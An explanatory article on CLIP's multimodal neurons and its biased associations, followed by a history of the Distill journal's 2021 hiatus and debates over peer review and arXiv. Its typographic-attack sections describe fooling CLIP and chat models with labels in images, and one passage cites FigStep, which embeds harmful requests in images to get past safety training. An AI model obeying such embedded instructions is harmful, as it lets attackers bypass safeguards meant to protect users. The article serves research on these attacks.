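These equations simplify the model, because the researchers used a method that favours short lists of neurons and then removed by hand some neurons that respond to fragments of spelling. But they also ran a causal test of each equation. They showed the model a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the equation's most important neuron, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up.

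"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also uses short lists of neurons to classify ordinary objects. A linear probe limited to about three neurons per class put the right answer among its top five guesses for 56.4% of ImageNet pictures. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would succeed only 0.5% of the time, though 56.4% is poor by modern standards. The probe relied on general neurons, such as a dog neuron that counted towards huskies, spaniels and collies. The resulting groups of classes roughly matched ImageNet's own hierarchy of categories, which was not part of CLIP's training.

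### What single neurons miss

CLIP can often recognize that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. In a post published alongside the paper, OpenAI reported that its team had looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none. CLIP's representation of the city didn't break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. The team suspected that CLIP encoded this information as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

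Other neurons combine different things whose written names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. These neurons respond to pictures of each thing as well as to the words. Goh and colleagues called them "conjoined" and suggested that they might be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart. Goh and colleagues could not rule out coincidence, because so many overlaps are possible.

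Later researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to look for directions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) starts from the premise that individual neurons are often polysemantic or impossible to interpret. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 76% figure, because the newer work studies a different architecture. It mostly examines the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Nothing in the residual stream favours individual neurons, whereas the cut-off at zero in a convolutional network does. The 2021 figure may well be right for the layer that Goh and colleagues studied but a poor guide to other CLIP models.

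*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's training. Its features are interpretable and multimodal, and the model still performs competitively on downstream tasks. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) sorts CLIP's features by how much of the surrounding image they depend on, arguing that naming a feature's concept isn't enough.

### Biased associations

Many of CLIP's associations reflect prejudices in its training data. One neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". An immigration neuron responds to Latin America. OpenAI also reported a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Among the emotion equations, the one for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, and the one for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people.

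A single neuron might give a misleading impression, so the researchers also compared whole patterns of activity. They showed pictures of individual words to CLIP's image side and subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words. The response to "Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the response to "Muslims", the highest for any word that did not contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, mainly because both are black text on a white background.

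Goh and colleagues didn't measure how much these associations affect CLIP's decisions about real photographs. They pointed out that having a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced, since a neuron for hateful content could help the model match a hateful image with a caption condemning it. The associations are best used as a list of places to test for biased behaviour.

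### Typographic attacks

If a written word excites the same neuron as the thing it names, writing the word on something else might fool the model. Radford proposed the idea, and Voss tested it. CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but when the team attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, CLIP chose "iPod" with near certainty. When they printed "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7% and that of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%.

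They then used linear probes to measure the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top answer to the intended class.

| Text on the picture | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels. The dollar signs activate a finance neuron that also responds to piggy banks, so the attack doesn't need the name of the class. These rates are not typical of arbitrary words, because the team had searched for effective attacks, partly by looking for neurons sensitive to text.

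Rohin Shah objected to the claim that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The picture shows an apple with a label, and the test makes CLIP choose one class name to complete a caption. CLIP may well represent both the apple and the label but have no way to report both. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, went further and argued that such examples were hardly attacks, citing demonstrations in which better prompts greatly reduced the effect.

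Later evidence supports much of this. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP more detailed descriptions to choose from, such as a cat with the word "dog" written on it, and found that it could then tell the animal from the writing. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on newer CLIP models and recovered the written word from the final layer with over 99% accuracy. Other probes recovered the object from the same layer, so information about the object remains even when a label is present.

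The objection doesn't remove the practical problem. The success rates in the table come from linear probes, which have no prompt to improve. Fuller options also require someone to guess in advance which words might appear in the picture. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes instructions. Telling it to ignore text made it more robust to misleading labels without anyone having to list the words.

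Fort tested how strongly text affects CLIP. Pasting the correct class name onto each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. Tiny, calculated changes to the pixels still switched the answer to any class Fort chose. Adding a new label switched it back, and another change to the pixels reversed it again. When Fort changed only the pixels within the label, the attack often failed, so the earlier changes were not simply making the word illegible. Text therefore strongly influences CLIP but has no special priority over the rest of the image.

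### Do the attacks still work?

Typographic attacks work on most models of CLIP's type. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Using the standard set of CLIP prompts, they tested whether 99 models would label each photo as the object or the word. The notes reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. A smaller relative of the model from the 2021 paper fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually chose the word. Versions of one architecture scored from 68% to 92% on the photos with notes, depending on their training data.

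Newer CLIP models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information from one part of the image to another. Hufe and colleagues found that a small number of heads in the second half of the network carry written words into the summary that CLIP uses for classification. Changing how much these heads attended to the image made the attacks stronger or weaker, which shows that they help the attacks work. Switching them off raised accuracy by up to 22 points on attacked ImageNet pictures and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary ones. The 2021 paper had identified neurons that respond to words but had not shown how the words reach them.

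The same repair helps much less in systems that combine an image encoder with a large language model. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a faster method to find the heads and improved five CLIP models by 8 to 36 points, depending on the model and the test. In seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3, switching off the heads gained less than two points on average. Westerhoff and colleagues also saw no clear benefit when they gave the chat model LLaVA a more robust image encoder. The language model seems to matter too. The smallest LLaVA they tested lost 39 points to the sticky notes and the largest lost 14, while GPT-4o lost about 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8.

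Those two commercial models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested whether six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could read two texts in the same picture, one in sharp outline and the other in soft shading over it. People read both in 96% of the pictures. The models usually read the outlined text but almost never the shaded one, even with instructions on how to find it. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines vanished, the models read the shaded text almost perfectly. The study tested reading, so it doesn't show whether a label would still make these models misname an object.

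Text in a picture can also act as an instruction to a chat model. *QuISE* (2026) traces this kind of attack back to the work on CLIP and cites FigStep, a method that puts harmful requests into images to get past safety training designed for typed text. Better prompts were a reasonable answer to the apple labeled "iPod", where CLIP had too few ways to describe the picture, but they help less when the picture itself contains a prompt.

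## Why Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus in July 2021

On 2 July 2021, less than three months after the last Circuits article, Distill's editors announced that the journal would take a year off, a break they might extend indefinitely. Papers already under review would go ahead. Thread authors could keep adding to existing threads, and the editors might publish a few commentaries. The template for Distill-style pages remained open source, and the editors hoped others would use it. Olah and Cammarata drafted the announcement with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

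### The theory the editors gave up

Distill's founders had expected a proper journal to win academic credit for interactive articles and other unusual formats, but acting like one limited what Distill could publish. In 2018 its editors decided to consider only articles that differed substantially from anything their authors had formally published elsewhere, because they thought Distill could lend legitimacy only as a primary place of publication. A researcher with a conference paper therefore couldn't simply turn it into a Distill article.

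By 2021 the editors no longer believed that publishing in Distill won authors much credit. Open-minded institutions seemed to take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in a journal like Distill didn't sway conservative ones. The editors had also concluded that most authors were held back by the great deal of work and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills the articles required, not by the lack of a venue.

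The editors based all this on their own experience. They cited no survey of hiring committees or of researchers who had decided against writing for Distill. By August 2018 the journal had attracted more than a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations each, enough for the top 2% of journals, although the editors admitted that the comparison favored a journal with so few papers. But we can't tell from these numbers how the same articles would have done on a personal website. Many of Distill's authors also worked in company laboratories, where academic credit probably counts for less, so the editors may have had little contact with the people who most needed a journal.

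Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, agreed about the effort, noting that each article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a specialist in the subject. But Oderinwale emphasized academic incentives more. Academics are often too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, so without a change in incentives, projects like Distill will mainly attract people outside universities. Effort and credit are hard to separate, since a researcher who got full credit for an interactive article could spend more time on it.

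### Mentors, judges and authors

Readers didn't see most of what the editors did for authors. The editors spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams, writing style and the structure of the explanation. The same editor who had championed an article for weeks then had to accept or reject it, which was hard for both editor and author. A journal was also a poor way to find people to mentor, because editors had to help whoever submitted, and the foundations of an article were often fixed by then.

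Sometimes an editor helped with an article enough to count as an author, and its authors offered to add the editor's name. This would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work, but the editor could then no longer judge the article independently. Another editor could take over the decision, though that exposed Distill to the complaint that it published too much by its own editors.

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, had made that complaint in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). Anderson counted 26 authors, 21 of whom worked at Google and 12 of whom edited the journal, and found it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal". Anderson also doubted the founders' claim that Distill was independent, because Google owned its web address and there seemed to be no record that the group behind it was a separate organization.

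Anderson's figure of 12 editors is misleading because it counts bylines. Six are Olah's, five are Carter's, and one belongs to Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after publishing in Distill. The editors' share is still large when counted by article. Olah or Carter was an author of seven of the first ten articles on Distill's own list. In 2021, Olah was an author of six of the ten papers in ML Anthology's *Distill 2021*: the five Circuits articles and the CLIP paper.

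Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied to Anderson that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publications were the ones that needed to adapt. He may be right about the journal's reputation, but he didn't address the conflict of interest.

The editors defended publishing their own articles in Distill by arguing that few people cared about this kind of article, and that those who did would inevitably both write and edit. They thought their articles were a good thing about Distill, and suspected that satisfied readers who kept quiet outnumbered the critics. Even so, they had held back several articles by editors that they thought were valuable, because of how publishing them would look.

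Arm's-length editors made the decisions on the articles that Distill did publish. Such safeguards have a poor record elsewhere. In *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective*, Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023) analyzed half a million papers from six publishers to see whether editors step aside when a colleague or recent collaborator submits a paper, and found that these policies are ineffective. They didn't study Distill, but its editors had written in 2018 that social ties were common in their small community. The editors expected the problem to shrink as their team grew, but in 2021 it was one of their reasons for the hiatus.

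### Burnout

Several volunteers burned out, and the editors suspected that the way they had set up the journal was partly to blame. They thought their goals conflicted. They wanted to mentor people but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write beautiful articles but also to run an independent venue. Extra work couldn't resolve either conflict, because the more an editor put into an article, the harder it became to reject and the more the editor's contribution looked like authorship.

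The editors also blamed unachievable goals. Spending fifty hours on someone else's article is roughly as much work as writing a short one, and they did it unpaid, on top of their jobs and with little public credit. They never settled how much they owed authors, so they constantly felt they were falling short. The journal's prize for outstanding explanations ran into similar trouble. It drew 59 entries, some of which were lecture series lasting many hours, and the editors still hadn't chosen a winner in August 2018. They admitted that this was partly due to perfectionism.

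The editors had anticipated much of this in 2018, when they described the "paralyzing dual roles" of mentor and judge. That year they adopted a more formal review process and planned to recruit more editors and find ways to help authors that didn't depend on individual mentoring. By 2021 they were spending less time on each article, but review had become slow and much like an ordinary journal's, and they weren't sure it was worth the authors' time.

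The editors thought that carrying on half-heartedly could do harm beyond the delays. Someone else might do the job better but hold back because Distill existed. People also cited Distill in conversations as proof of what a journal could do for machine learning, so the editors were supporting a model they no longer believed in. And others might aim for a standard of editing that Distill's own volunteers couldn't sustain.

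The editors considered handing the journal over, but they thought much of its value lay in its "weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they felt protective of that. This fits awkwardly with their worry about standing in other people's way. Closing the journal left room for a rival, but in 2025 Oderinwale still found no successor. This suggests that Distill's existence wasn't the main thing stopping other people, and supports the editors' view that the work itself was the obstacle. Oderinwale also blamed the team for not making its methods easier to copy, and recommended reusable diagrams that authors could embed in their own articles.

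### The case for self-publication

The editors expected authors to publish most papers themselves, either on one-off websites or on a shared server, a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv". The name refers to arXiv, where researchers in physics, machine learning and other fields post papers without waiting for peer review. The editors argued that self-publication is fast, allows any format, and frees authors from having to fit the scope of an existing journal.

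The editors argued that in journal review, authors have the most at stake but the least control, while editors and reviewers have no particular reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments before publishing can keep the process moving themselves, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper. The editors thought this informal review was often faster and produced more useful comments.

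A journal also gives researchers from different institutions a neutral place to publish together. A joint article on one organization's blog can look as though it belongs to that organization. The editors' solution was to give each article its own website, as the researcher David Ha had already done with Distill's template.

The editors conceded that peer review can catch errors and misinformation, save readers from papers that aren't worth their time, give junior researchers feedback, and make rival groups answer each other's criticisms. Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, may also make decisions fairer. But the editors doubted that journals achieve these things efficiently. They thought that for every paper on a subject like COVID, where errors could harm the public, there are thousands read only by the few specialists who would review them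 anyway.

The editors therefore wanted reviewers to concentrate on important and controversial papers. Distill had tried this with a disputed paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), publishing six comments and the original authors' replies. The editors found that reviewers would put in orders of magnitude more energy when the paper mattered and their comments counted as a contribution. *Position* (2025), which proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine-learning conferences, similarly argues for re-examining work after publication.

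Other critics share the editors' doubts about how well peer review catches errors. *Ending support for legacy academic publishing*, a researcher's essay, points out that a paper typically has only two reviewers, and that journals rarely correct the mistakes people find later. This is a good argument that peer review is weak, but it doesn't follow that informal comments would catch more errors.

The proposal is least convincing for junior researchers, because informal review depends on knowing the right people. Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* reports a debate on peer review in which an early-career humanities researcher said that reviewers had often improved work before publication. The blog's author replied that people give much better comments when they are interested than when they feel obliged to. That may be true, but many papers attract no interest. Oderinwale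 observed that most papers on alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, have no comments. Distill's editors hoped to help junior researchers in other ways but didn't say how.

Self-publishing authors also lose some practical services. Distill's articles appeared in Google Scholar and had permanent identifiers, which researchers use to find and cite papers. Registering these identifiers requires fees, record-keeping and stable hosting, as Oderinwale noted, and this is a lot for one person to manage.

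### What arXiv's cap adds

arXiv has since provided a harsher test. It doesn't conduct peer review, but volunteer moderators check that papers meet its standards. Submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained on arXiv's behalf that AI tools had removed the old practical limit on how quickly people could produce papers. On 1 October arXiv imposed a limit of its own, as a stopgap. Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once.

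Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the news site 404 Media that a small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). The cap didn't reverse the trend, and submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, had already turned away papers about AI models for about three months to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

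Self-publication on a shared server is cheap for authors partly because volunteers screen the papers. A "Distill Arxiv" would also have needed screeners, and Distill had run out of volunteer time while publishing only a handful of papers a year. According to Avasthi (2026), arXiv now accepts review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review, the system it was supposed to replace. Gault reported that this restriction covers computer science, and an explanatory article like Distill's might well count as a review.

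The same volume of submissions would presumably overwhelm a traditional journal's reviewers sooner, because peer review takes far more time per paper than moderation. Avasthi objected that arXiv was letting its volunteers' available time determine how much science enters the record, and that even rejected papers count toward an author's limit. One-off websites avoid the limit, but then readers have to do the screening.

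### After the announcement

Distill published two more articles, both on 2 September 2021. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) and its companion, *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs*, are about graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules and social networks. They were probably among the papers already under review in July.

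In 2026, those articles were still the newest on Distill's list, and the journal no longer accepted submissions. According to its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the journal "operated 2016-2021" and is on indefinite hiatus.

Olah moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and continued the Circuits work there, now on language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, was the first paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* and appeared on 22 December 2021. The team explained on the series' home page that it would previously have submitted to Distill, but was now following Ha's example and making its own website. Carter had joined the team by 2024.

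The new Transformer Circuits Thread has already run for almost as long as Distill did, and it is still publishing. RSS Parrot's automated feed of the site includes an article from 6 July 2026. Besides long interactive papers, the team has released exercises, videos and software. It also shares early results in short updates and asks readers not to treat them as mature papers. Distill's editors had worried in 2018 that their high standards discouraged this kind of sharing.

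So the editors were right that ambitious interactive research could continue without a journal. But this is an easy case, since the authors work for a company that pays for their time and already has plenty of readers. It doesn't show how a graduate student with a good explanation but no web developer would fare. Anthropic left open the possibility of hosting collaborations with other institutions, but outside researchers who published there would be using a company's own site rather than a neutral one.
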